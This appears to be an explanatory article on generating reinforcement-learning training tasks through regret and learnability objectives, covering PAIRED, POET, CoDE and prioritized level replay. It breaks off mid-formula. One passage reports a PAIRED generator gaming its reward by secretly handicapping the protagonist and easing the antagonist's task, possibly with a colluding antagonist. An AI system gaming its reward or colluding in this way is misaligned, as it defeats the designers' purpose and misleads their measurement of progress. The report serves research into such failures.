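# Regret and learnability objectives for generating training tasks that are neither unsolvable nor trivial

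## Why task generators drift towards impossible or trivial tasks

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For most of the field's history, people supplied the tasks by building a game, drawing a maze, or collecting mathematics problems with their answers. In automatic task generation, one system, the *generator*, produces tasks and another, the *solver*, attempts them. The outcomes train the solver and, in many designs, the generator.

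The tasks may be physical or spatial, such as mazes and obstacle courses. Research on these is usually called unsupervised environment design. A developer leaves some parameters of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm fills them in; one complete filling is a *level*. The tasks may also be questions that one language model writes for another, or for a copy of itself. The names for the generator and solver vary widely. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls the generator an adversary and the solver a protagonist. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) lists Challenger, Proposer and Questioner as names for the generator, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which is about formal theorem proving, uses Conjecturer.

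A task generator can keep producing new tasks indefinitely and make them harder as the solver improves. But it needs its own reward, and the two most obvious choices both fail. A generator rewarded when the solver fails drifts towards tasks that nobody could solve, and one rewarded when the solver succeeds drifts towards tasks that the solver mastered long ago. In both cases the solver stops learning because of how reinforcement learning turns attempts into updates.

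### What a solver learns from an attempt

A *policy* is the solver's rule for acting: given what the solver observes, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, or, in a coarser description, the whole answer. A *reward* is a number that the environment or a checker hands back. The *return* is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less:

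G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that language-model training normally sets the discount factor γ to 1, because the complete answer is what matters. Many tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The average return on such a task is the probability of success, called the *pass rate*, p. It must be estimated from a handful of attempts; for example, four successes in sixteen attempts give an estimate of 0.25.

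Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ after each batch of attempts, by an amount proportional to

Ψ · ∇ log π(action | observation).

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and Ψ measures how well things turned out. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative. Using the raw return as Ψ gives noisy updates, so most methods subtract a baseline, which is roughly the expected return. The difference is called the *advantage*.

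Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the attempts themselves. The older method PPO trains a second network to predict returns. GRPO instead has the solver attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

In the training runs that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and a rule-based check marked each one right or wrong. If 8 are right, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only 1 is right, it gets about +3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, which is why *Mechanistically Interpreting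 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small stabilising constant in its account of the method.) GRPO's penalty for straying from a reference model still acts on the parameters, but it is unrelated to the task, so the 16 attempts use computing time without teaching the solver anything about the task.

For any policy-gradient method, not just GRPO, the expected update is zero on a task where every attempt earns the same return. Subtracting a constant from all returns leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and subtracting the shared return makes every return zero. A policy-gradient method can therefore learn from a task only if different attempts produce different outcomes.

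### Four tasks under three rules

The table compares four mazes, each paying 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. In maze A, a wall seals off the goal. Maze B is an open room where the solver always reaches the goal. Maze C has a fork where the solver goes the right way on half its attempts. Maze D has a long, winding route to the goal that the solver has not yet found. The last three columns give the score a generator gets for each maze under three simple rules.

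| Task | Best possible return | Pass rate p | Random generation | Reward for solver failure (1 − p) | Reward for solver success (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsolvable | 0 | 0 | same for all | 1 | 0 |
| B: always solved | 1 | 1 | same for all | 0 | 1 |
| C: solved half the time | 1 | 0.5 | same for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: solvable, never yet solved | 1 | 0 | same for all | 1 | 0 |

Random generation, or *domain randomization*, draws the open parameters by chance and ignores the solver. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, describe it as assigning every level the same constant utility. In the example, one draw in four lands on C, the only maze from which the solver can currently learn. The odds are worse in real task spaces. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a simulated point that had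 to reach target positions while confined to a thin slab of a larger space. With two dimensions, 20% of the space was feasible; with six, only about 0.02% was, and training on uniformly random goals did badly because almost every goal was out of reach. Random placement also seldom lines blocks up into corridors. When Dennis and colleagues trained solvers on random levels and then tested them in two human-designed mazes, the solvers reached the goal in none of the trials.

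*Minimax generation* rewards the generator for the solver's failure. It is named after the resulting game, in which the solver maximises a return that the generator minimises. The score does depend on the solver's performance, and the mastered maze B gets the lowest of the four. But A and D both score 1, because the rule uses only the return the solver achieved and ignores the return that was possible. Once the solver begins to find its way through D, D's score falls, whereas A's stays at 1 permanently. Impossible mazes are also easy to produce, since a few blocks around the goal are enough.

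Dennis and colleagues observed this drift in practice. Their minimax generator built mazes with unreachable goals, and the solvers it trained completed 10% of trials in one of the two hand-designed mazes and none in the other. In a second test, the generator applied disturbing forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. For the first 300 training iterations, the experimenters capped those forces, letting them grow from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. After they removed the cap, the generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. Minimax generation can therefore work while someone constrains the generator to solvable tasks, but the person choosing the constraint then largely sets the difficulty. Language models can be trained with the same objective. In the basic set-up of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025),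 a Challenger writes queries to minimise the reward that the Solver earns for answering them.

This weakness predates machine learning. Dennis and colleagues trace minimax generation to the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin principle, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In their counterexample, one policy gets a reward of 0 in each of two environments, and another gets 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin picks the policy that always gets 0, giving up 100 to avoid losing 1, because the choice depends only on the second environment, where no policy can get more than 0.

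Rewarding the generator for the solver's success replaces the incentive to build A with an incentive to build B. B keeps earning the maximum score of 1 even though the solver learns nothing from it. Florensa and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem, in which training may keep returning to a small set of already mastered goals if the only requirement on a goal is that the solver reach it often enough.

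Both failures occur because a reward that only rises or only falls with the pass rate is highest at one end of the scale, and the solver learns nothing at either end. One repair is to use a score that peaks somewhere in the middle, which would select C. But no function of the pass rate alone can distinguish A from D, because they have the same pass rate. They differ in their best possible return, which is hard to determine for a new task because it requires knowing how well someone could do on a task that perhaps nobody has solved.

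### Early attempts to aim for the middle

Three projects from 2017 to 2019 tackled this problem before regret and learnability objectives took their present form. Bailey and colleagues trace today's language-model versions back to two of these projects.

In *asymmetric self-play*, which Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, proposed, the generator has to perform each task before setting it. A policy they call Alice acts in the environment for a while and then stops. A second policy, Bob, must either repeat what Alice did from the same starting point or undo it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

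R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −γ · t_B,

where γ is now only a scaling factor and has nothing to do with discounting. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that Alice left over. Take a limit of 80 steps and set γ to 1. When Alice spends 10 steps and Bob also needs 10, Alice earns nothing. If Bob needs 25, Alice earns 15, and if Bob fails altogether Alice earns 70 − 10 = 60. But had Alice spent 30 steps on a task that Bob failed, the reward would have been only 50 − 30 = 20. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

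This addresses both impossible and trivial tasks. A task like A never comes up, because Alice has just done whatever Bob is to repeat, and a task like B earns Alice no reward once Bob is as quick as she is. Alice's learning matters too. In a corridor of 25 positions, a version of Alice that moved at random helped Bob at the very start but held him back later, since random steps seldom lead far and Bob was never set a long journey. The scheme requires an environment that is either resettable or nearly reversible, and it can only set tasks that Alice is able to do. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) later applied the idea to robots handling objects. As Dennis and colleagues point out, the scheme does not extend to designing a new maze, because Alice produces trajectories inside an environment that already exists.

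Florensa and colleagues trained a generator network to produce *goals of intermediate difficulty*, which they defined as goals that the current policy reaches with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The exact thresholds hardly mattered because each pass rate was estimated from at most four attempts, so any lower threshold below 0.25 and any upper one above 0.75 gave practically the same labels. In effect, a goal qualified if the policy succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Only about 20% of the generated goals fell inside the band, yet a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze learned faster with this method than with uniform sampling or with their adaptation of asymmetric self-play.

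Of the four mazes, this rule would keep C and exclude A and D. Florensa and colleagues assumed that a policy that has mastered some goals will sometimes reach others nearby. Hard goals such as D would then enter the band once the solver has learned their neighbours. This assumption is plausible for positions in a maze, but less obviously true of mathematics problems, where it may not be clear what counts as a neighbour.

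Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved a population of obstacle courses alongside a population of two-legged walkers, with one walker per course. A course could produce mutated offspring once its walker scored at least 200, slightly below the 230 that counted as solving it. The system tested a walker on each new course and kept the course only if the score was between 50 and 300. When too many courses qualified, it admitted the lowest-scoring ones first. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, accepted a new task only if at least one current solver could already complete it. POET dropped that requirement, so it could keep a course that no walker had finished if one had got partway through.

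POET's results also show that tasks like D exist and that training on them directly can fail. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same optimiser. The best scores in five runs were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, all below the 230 needed. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. POET's own walkers had got past such obstacles by training on easier courses and using skills transferred from other walkers.

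However, people chose the thresholds of 50 and 300 for one walking simulator. The thresholds depend on a reward that gives credit for partial progress, which a right-or-wrong question does not. Even in the simulator, a middling score is weak evidence that a course can be finished, because a walker could pass 50 on easy ground that ends at an uncrossable gap. Dennis and colleagues also objected to the computing time that POET uses to generate and test courses that it then discards.

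Later work has mostly used two remedies, regret and learnability. A task's regret is the best return achievable on it minus the solver's return. Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED algorithm estimates regret with the help of a second solver. A task's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. This is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time.

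## Regret measured against a second solver: PAIRED

In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues train the second solver on the same levels as the first and use its return as an estimate of the best possible return. *PACE* (2026) describes PAIRED as the first principled method for environment design.

### The formal definition

Researchers usually model an environment of this kind as a partially observable Markov decision process. The model lists the possible actions A, observations O and states S, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function that determines what the solver sees in each state, a reward function, and the discount factor γ. Dennis and colleagues add one more item, Θ, the set of values that the free parameters can take, and let the transitions depend on it:

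T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S),

where Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The result is an *underspecified environment*, and choosing a θ from Θ turns it into a level. In a maze, θ holds the positions of the walls, start and goal. The parameters may also change at every time step, in which case θ is a whole sequence of values, such as the force pushing on each joint of a robot at each moment.

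Let U(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ. The regret of π on that level is

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

It is zero when no policy could do better on the level, and otherwise positive. A *minimax-regret* policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

π ∈ argmin over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ].

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 for decisions in which the probabilities of the circumstances are unknown. In the earlier counterexample to Wald's maximin rule, the policy that always gets 0 has a regret of 100 in the first environment, while the other policy's regret never exceeds 1. Savage's rule therefore picks the policy that Wald's rule rejects. Dennis and colleagues match random generation to a third rule from the same literature, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all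 possibilities as equally likely.

### One training step

PAIRED trains three networks together. The *protagonist* is the solver that the developer wants to end up with. The *antagonist* is a second solver, and the generator (Dennis and colleagues' "adversary") builds the levels. A training step runs as follows:

1. The generator chooses θ, which fixes a level.
2. The protagonist attempts the level several times.
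3. The antagonist attempts the same level several times.
4. The algorithm computes the gap between the antagonist's return and the protagonist's.
5. The generator and the antagonist each receive the gap as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and a standard reinforcement-learning update follows for all three.

In the maze experiments, the generator worked on a grid with 169 free squares. It placed the solver's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks one at a time, and received a reward only after both solvers had played the finished maze. The solvers saw only a 5 × 5 patch of squares.

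The protagonist has no influence over the antagonist's return, so it can shrink the gap only by raising its own return. Training it on the gap therefore pushes it in much the same direction as training it on the environment's ordinary reward, but the antagonist's performance adds noise. Dennis and colleagues tried both, and solvers trained on the ordinary reward learned to complete longer mazes, although the paper's main transfer results came from solvers trained on regret.

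For the gap itself, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average:

Regret ≈ max U(antagonist's attempts) − mean U(protagonist's attempts).

The maze reward was 1 − 0.9 · M/T for reaching the goal at step M with a limit of T steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the antagonist's best attempt takes 50, which earns 0.82. The protagonist fails three times, then reaches the goal in 200 steps on its fourth attempt, which earns 0.28 and brings its mean return to 0.07. The estimated regret is 0.82 − 0.07 = 0.75.

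Using the antagonist's maximum gives a better estimate when the two solvers are equally good. In maze C, where the solver takes the right fork half the time, the difference between two average returns would be about zero. But an antagonist with several attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, so the estimate comes out at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the true regret. (It overstates the regret when success depends on luck that no policy could control.)

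The table scores the four mazes from the previous section, again with a reward of 1 for success and no speed bonus.

| Task | Protagonist's mean | Antagonist's best | PAIRED's estimate | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: always solved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: solved half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: antagonist has found the route | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: antagonist has not found it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

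The generator gets no reward for A, because no agent can reach the goal and the gap is 0 − 0. It gets none for B either. It gets a reward for D only once the antagonist can solve it; until then, PAIRED scores D the same as A. PAIRED detects only whether one particular solver has solved a level, not whether the level is solvable in principle.

D also outranks C once the antagonist knows the route, even though the protagonist always fails on D and so cannot yet learn anything from it by policy gradients. High regret means that there is something to learn on a level, but not necessarily that the protagonist can learn it by practising there.

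### Why speed matters

Dennis and colleagues argue that regret should favour the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, provided that the reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly. Under the maze reward with a limit of 250 steps, if the antagonist solves one maze in 10 steps and another in 100, its returns are 0.964 and 0.64. If the protagonist always fails both, its return is 0 in each, so the generator gets a higher reward for the maze with the shorter solution. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the gap closes and the generator has to produce a harder one to be rewarded. They compare this with the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone.

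The argument fails without the speed bonus. In *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a generator that can only build solvable tasks, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The best possible return is then 1 on every task, so regret is 1 minus the solver's return. Maximising regret is therefore the same as minimising the solver's return, which is the minimax objective. In their example, the solver can only step forwards or backwards along a chain of states, and it earns the positive reward only at the far end. The chance of reaching the end by random exploration falls exponentially with the length of the chain, so the generator maximises regret by making the chain as long as it can. They argue that maximising regret under these conditions could slow learning more than random generation would.

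### What the theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, every minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level, whatever algorithm produced the policy. The first assumption is that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, meaning that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of returns within either group. The second is that at least one policy succeeds on every solvable level.

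Let C be the gap. The policy that succeeds on every solvable level has regret below C on all levels. On a solvable level, its return is below the best by at most the spread among successes, and on an unsolvable level by at most the spread among failures, and both spreads are smaller than C. A policy that fails a solvable level has regret of at least C there, so its worst-case regret is larger and it cannot be a minimax-regret policy.

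Random generation lacks this property. An example in the paper's appendix has five levels, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. One policy gets 75 on every level. Five other policies each get 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. These five policies average 80 on uniformly random levels, so training for the best average favours a policy that fails one level in five. Changing how often each level appears does not help, because at least one of the five still averages 80 or more under any fixed mixture. Minimax regret selects the first policy because its regret never exceeds 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level it fails.

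The assumption about outcomes is stricter than it looks, and the maze reward in Dennis and colleagues' experiments does not satisfy it. That reward is between 0.1 and almost 1 for success and 0 for failure, so rewards for success vary by about 0.9, while the lowest is only 0.1 above failure. A smaller speed bonus would satisfy the assumption and still favour easy levels.

The other theorem, which concerns PAIRED itself, assumes that the three networks have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that none of them could do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. It also assumes that the antagonist and the generator could not do better against the protagonist even by changing together. The pair can then be treated as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, and the minimax theorem implies that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy.

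The joint condition matters because an equilibrium need not satisfy it. Suppose neither solver can get through D and the generator builds only B. The generator would gain nothing by switching to D, because the antagonist would fail there too, and the antagonist would gain nothing by learning the route through D, because the generator never builds it. None of the three can gain by changing alone, so they are in equilibrium, even though the generator and antagonist could each raise their reward from 0 to 1 by changing together. For equilibria of this sort, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak. They also acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge, and neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium.

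### The maze and hopper experiments

Dennis and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and gave every trained solver ten trials in each test maze, none of which it had seen before. In the mazes named Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED's protagonists reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for minimax training and 0% in both for training on random levels. The methods differed little in simple tests that changed only the number of blocks, though minimax training did noticeably worse with 50 blocks.

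As the theory predicts, PAIRED's generator began with short paths and few blocks and gradually built longer routes, which the protagonist learned to complete. Neither minimax training nor a version with populations of generators and solvers, meant to approximate POET, produced solvers that could complete longer mazes than random generation did.

The result depended on how the generator built its mazes. In another version, it moved across the grid square by square and placed the start, the goal, a block or nothing on each. The longest routes that solvers then learned averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version that Dennis and colleagues adopted. They suspect that an untrained generator working square by square mostly produces impossible mazes. Both solvers fail on these, so the gap is zero and the generator has no signal to learn from.

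Later experiments cast doubt on PAIRED's reported advantage over random levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), which shares a lead author with the original paper, points out that PAIRED's generator had been allowed 50 blocks per maze and the random baseline only 25. With 50 blocks for both, PAIRED did worse than random generation, because random mazes that dense already have enough structure to train capable solvers. With 25 blocks for both and 250 million training steps, PAIRED's average return over eight test mazes was 0.2, against 0.4 for random levels and 0.0 for minimax. The original figures are therefore good evidence that regret avoids the collapse of minimax training, but not that PAIRED beats random generation.

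The experiment with the simulated hopping robot supports the first of these conclusions in a different setting. Once the cap on the generator's forces was removed, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero, while PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible. PAIRED's protagonist also performed better when Dennis and colleagues varied the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

### How the three-way training breaks down

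In practice PAIRED measures regret against the antagonist, so the antagonist's skill limits what the protagonist can learn. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that if the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist eventually catches up, the gap between them disappears, and the generator can no longer find levels that would improve the protagonist further. There is also no gap at the start of training on hard tasks, when both solvers fail everything. Gur and colleagues (2022) report that in mazes where solvers had to find keys, open doors and carry objects, often none of the solvers earned any reward, and training on regret alone stalled.

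The generator is also hard to train. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give three reasons in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. The generator makes a long series of choices before it gets a single reward, so it is hard to tell which choices mattered. The space of possible levels is very large. Both solvers also keep changing, so a level that once produced a high reward may later produce none. In their maze runs, the generator's *entropy*, a measure of how widely its choices are spread, collapsed before training ended. The generator kept producing a narrow range of designs, and in one set-up its mazes became steadily emptier.

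In other cases the antagonist keeps doing well and the protagonist falls behind. Jiang and colleagues saw this in a car-racing simulator, where the generator lays out a track by placing up to 12 points that define a closed curve. PAIRED's tracks became simpler over time, in ways that happened to suit the antagonist. Mediratta and colleagues studied the same failure and found that after 5 million steps the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks, while the antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks, drove them easily. The generator's reward encouraged such tracks, since an easy track that the protagonist fails yields a large gap. But the protagonist was not learning from them, so the gap never closed and the reward kept favoring the same kind of track.

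*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes a stranger failure. Dennis and colleagues had tried PAIRED on a robot-control task in which the generator changed the resistance of the robot's joints during the attempt. The generator seemed to treat the two solvers differently, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap and raised the rewards of both the generator and the antagonist, without producing any level that tested the two solvers fairly.

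The researchers did not establish how the generator told the solvers apart. The protagonist and antagonist may have visited different states, so that the generator could tell from the current state which of them was playing. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the generator could recognise. In the published hopper experiment, the generator could not tell the solvers apart this way, because it saw only the time step and both solvers received the same forces. A maze generator cannot do so either, since it finishes the level before either solver enters. The risk arises when the generator can act during an attempt and observe something that depends on the solver.

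### Attempts to stabilise it

One repair drops the fixed roles. In the *Flexible PAIRED* method that Gur and colleagues proposed in 2021, whichever of the two solvers does better on a level counts as the antagonist for that level. If their returns are R₁ and R₂, the generator's reward is

max(R₁, R₂) − ½(R₁ + R₂),

which equals half the absolute difference between them. The reward is never negative, and it stays positive as long as one solver is ahead, whichever one it is. A solver that gets stuck no longer sets a permanent ceiling, because the other can overtake it and become the new standard.

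This does not help when both solvers do equally badly, so Gur and colleagues added a budget term that ties the complexity of a level to the better solver's return. Their generator built websites out of 40 components, such as text boxes, menus and product carousels, and could also add nothing. The budget term pushes the generator towards adding nothing while the better solver's return is negative, and towards adding more components once that return is positive.

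Gur and colleagues trained solvers to follow instructions, such as to book a flight, and tested them on websites they had not seen in training. The original PAIRED failed to learn. Flexible PAIRED did considerably better, and with the budget term it succeeded on more than 80% of tasks at the lowest of four difficulty levels. But in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the same flexible rule had done worse than the original, as had a version with a larger population of solvers. They attribute this to the antagonist repeatedly changing identity, which prevents it from coordinating with the generator. The equilibrium theorem assumes that the two can coordinate. Whether the flexible rule's benefits outweigh this loss of coordination appears to depend on the environment.

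The 2022 paper developed the web-navigation method into an algorithm called CoDE. Its generator's reward is a weighted sum of a regret term and a difficulty term. The regret term is the best solver's average return minus the average over all solvers. The difficulty term rewards the generator for each component it adds if the best solver scores above one threshold, and penalizes it for each component if that solver scores below another. With two solvers, as in PAIRED, CoDE's success rates on unseen login, address, payment, flight-booking and shopping tasks ranged from 92% to 98%, compared with 6% to 20% for PAIRED. CoDE solved 45% of the mazes with keys and doors, and PAIRED solved 16%.

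Most of this improvement seems to come from the difficulty term. Gur and colleagues found that this term alone was enough for simpler tasks such as the payment form, and that regret contributed on more complicated ones. But the difficulty term needs hand-chosen thresholds, as POET did, and a measure of how hard a level is. The number of components works well for web forms, though Gur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not correspond to difficulty in other tasks. Where it doesn't, a generator would have to rely on something more general, such as regret.

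Mediratta and colleagues kept PAIRED's regret but changed how the generator and solvers are trained. They added an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping choices varied, to the generator and both solvers. They also tried *behavioural cloning*, which adds a penalty to the protagonist's update when its choice of actions differs from the antagonist's. This addresses the weakness that D exposes, because the protagonist can learn by imitating a solver that succeeds on D. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

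The table gives Mediratta and colleagues' results on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits and on twelve test mazes after training on two kinds of maze. The last row is for prioritized level replay and ACCEL, stronger methods that select or edit randomly generated levels instead of training a generator.

| Method | Trained on 25-block mazes: solved | Trained on 0–60-block mazes: solved | Racing: mean return |
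|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| With entropy bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| With one-way cloning | 18% | 49% | 129 |
| With two-way cloning | 18% | 11% | 220 |
| With entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 59% | 47% | 386 |
| With entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 39% | 45% | 641 |
| Level selection or editing | 64% (replay) | 61% (ACCEL) | 531 (replay) |

The entropy bonus helped everywhere and accounts for most of the recovery on the racing tracks. Adding it is a modest change, since the earlier PAIRED runs had set it to zero, and the improvement suggests that part of PAIRED's poor record came from bad tuning. Cloning had a much less consistent effect. The two-way version gave the best racing result but harmed the solvers in the mazes, and cloning without the entropy bonus made the 25-block results worse. Someone applying PAIRED to a new environment would not know in advance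 which combination to use. The tuned versions' results may also be slightly inflated, because three of the twelve mazes and three of the 20 tracks were also used to choose the settings.

Mediratta and colleagues replaced the trained generator with random edits to existing levels, but still scored the levels by the gap between two solvers. This did worse in the mazes than adding the entropy bonus. On a two-legged walking task, it beat PAIRED but not ACCEL, which makes the same kind of edits but scores levels from a single solver's errors. At least in these tests, using a second solver did not estimate regret better than using the first solver's errors alone.

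REPAIRED, by Jiang and colleagues, combines PAIRED with a store of past levels. The two solvers play each new level only to measure the gap, and train only on stored levels with high estimated regret. This raised the average return in the 25-block mazes from 0.2 to 0.4, matching random generation. On the racing tracks, REPAIRED clearly beat PAIRED but fell short of random generation.

All of these variants train at least two solvers to obtain one. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) states that training the protagonist and antagonist separately takes millions of environment samples, and *PACE* presents prioritized level replay as a way to avoid the extra training that an explicit antagonist requires.

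## Regret estimated from the solver's own record: prioritized level replay and ACCEL

PAIRED needs a second solver to estimate how much better the first could have done on a level. Training a single solver already provides some of that information. PPO, the training algorithm used in the experiments below, has a *value network* that predicts the return from the solver's current position onwards. Comparing this prediction with the return the solver then gets, or with its best return so far on the same level, gives a rough estimate of regret with almost no extra computation.

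*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) used such comparisons to choose training levels. Its method, PLR, also has no trained generator. It draws levels at random, keeps track of which ones seem worth another attempt, and returns to those. The simulator only has to be able to recreate a level, for instance from its random seed.

### The replay loop

Each training episode runs as follows:

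1. The algorithm decides by a weighted coin toss whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
2. It draws a new level from the random generator, or a stored level from a buffer according to the formula below.
3. The solver attempts the level, and the attempt goes into the next policy update.
4. The algorithm scores the level from that attempt and notes the episode number.
5. If the level is new and the buffer is full, it replaces the stored level with the smallest chance of replay, provided that the new level has the higher score.

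The first experiments mostly used fixed sets of training levels, so the algorithm could keep a score for every level it had seen. It replayed levels more often as fewer unseen ones remained. An extension to an unlimited supply of levels introduced the limited-size buffer, which later work adopted.

The chance of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ).

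Here rankᵢ is level i's position when the stored levels are sorted by score, with the highest at 1. The temperature β sets how strongly the algorithm prefers levels at the top of the list. The counter c is the number of episodes so far, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the solver last played level i, so c − Cᵢ measures how stale the score is. The coefficient ρ, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between score and staleness.

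Suppose the buffer holds four levels, ranked 1 to 4, and the solver last played them 10, 20, 30 and 40 episodes ago. With β = 1, the score term gives them chances of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The staleness term gives 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. With ρ = 0.1, the combined chances are about 44%, 24%, 17% and 15%.

PLR needs the staleness term because a level's score reflects how the solver performed the last time it played that level. A level that was difficult ten thousand episodes ago may be trivial now, and the only way to find out is to have the solver try it again. In the first experiments, PLR outperformed uniform sampling only when the formula used both the score and staleness terms.

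The temperature β strongly affects how often the highest-scoring levels are replayed. Jiang and colleagues (2020) set β to 0.1 in their main experiments, which raises 1/rank to the tenth power. The second-ranked level then has about a thousandth of the weight of the first, so nearly every score-based replay uses the current highest-scoring level. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) lists a temperature of 1 and a buffer of 50,000 levels, which give the top level about 9% of the score-based draws.

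### Scores from prediction errors

The scores build on the *temporal-difference error*, which measures how much the outlook changes in one step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

V(sₜ) is the value network's prediction at step t, rₜ is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor. If the solver turns a corner and the goal comes into view, V rises and δ is positive. Adding up the errors from step t onwards gives an estimate of the advantage:

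Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count. If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and Âₜ is the return collected from step t onwards minus the return predicted at step t.

The original PLR score is the average absolute value of Âₜ over the T steps of an attempt. Jiang and colleagues (2020) reasoned that the value network's predictions are wrong most often at the edge of the solver's ability, where its results keep changing. On a level far beyond its ability, the solver always fails, so the value network learns to predict failure and its error is small.

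"Prioritized Level Replay" tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Solvers trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. PLR's average test return was 128% of uniform sampling's, with statistically significant gains in 10 games. UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the solver sees during training, reached 130%, and the two methods together reached 176%. In a set of obstructed mazes, a solver trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on unseen levels than one trained on uniform samples from all of the roughly 4 billion possible levels. PLR had no information about difficulty, but it moved towards harder mazes as training went on. A useful order emerged only after about 4,000 updates.

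However, the size of a prediction error is not regret. If an unsolvable maze looks promising and the network predicts a return of 0.3, the solver's failure produces an error of 0.3, although nobody could have done better. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced the original score with two others. *Positive value loss* counts only pleasant surprises:

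PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Âₜ, 0).

The unsolvable maze now scores zero, because the solver never does better than predicted. In maze C, where the solver takes the right fork half the time, an accurate network predicts 0.5 at the start. A successful attempt exceeds that prediction by 0.5 and a failed one adds nothing, so the score depends partly on whether the latest attempt happened to succeed. Jiang and colleagues describe the estimate as highly biased, because it compares the solver with what its current policy achieves, which may be far from the best possible.

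*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) reduces this bias by using the solver's whole history on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)),

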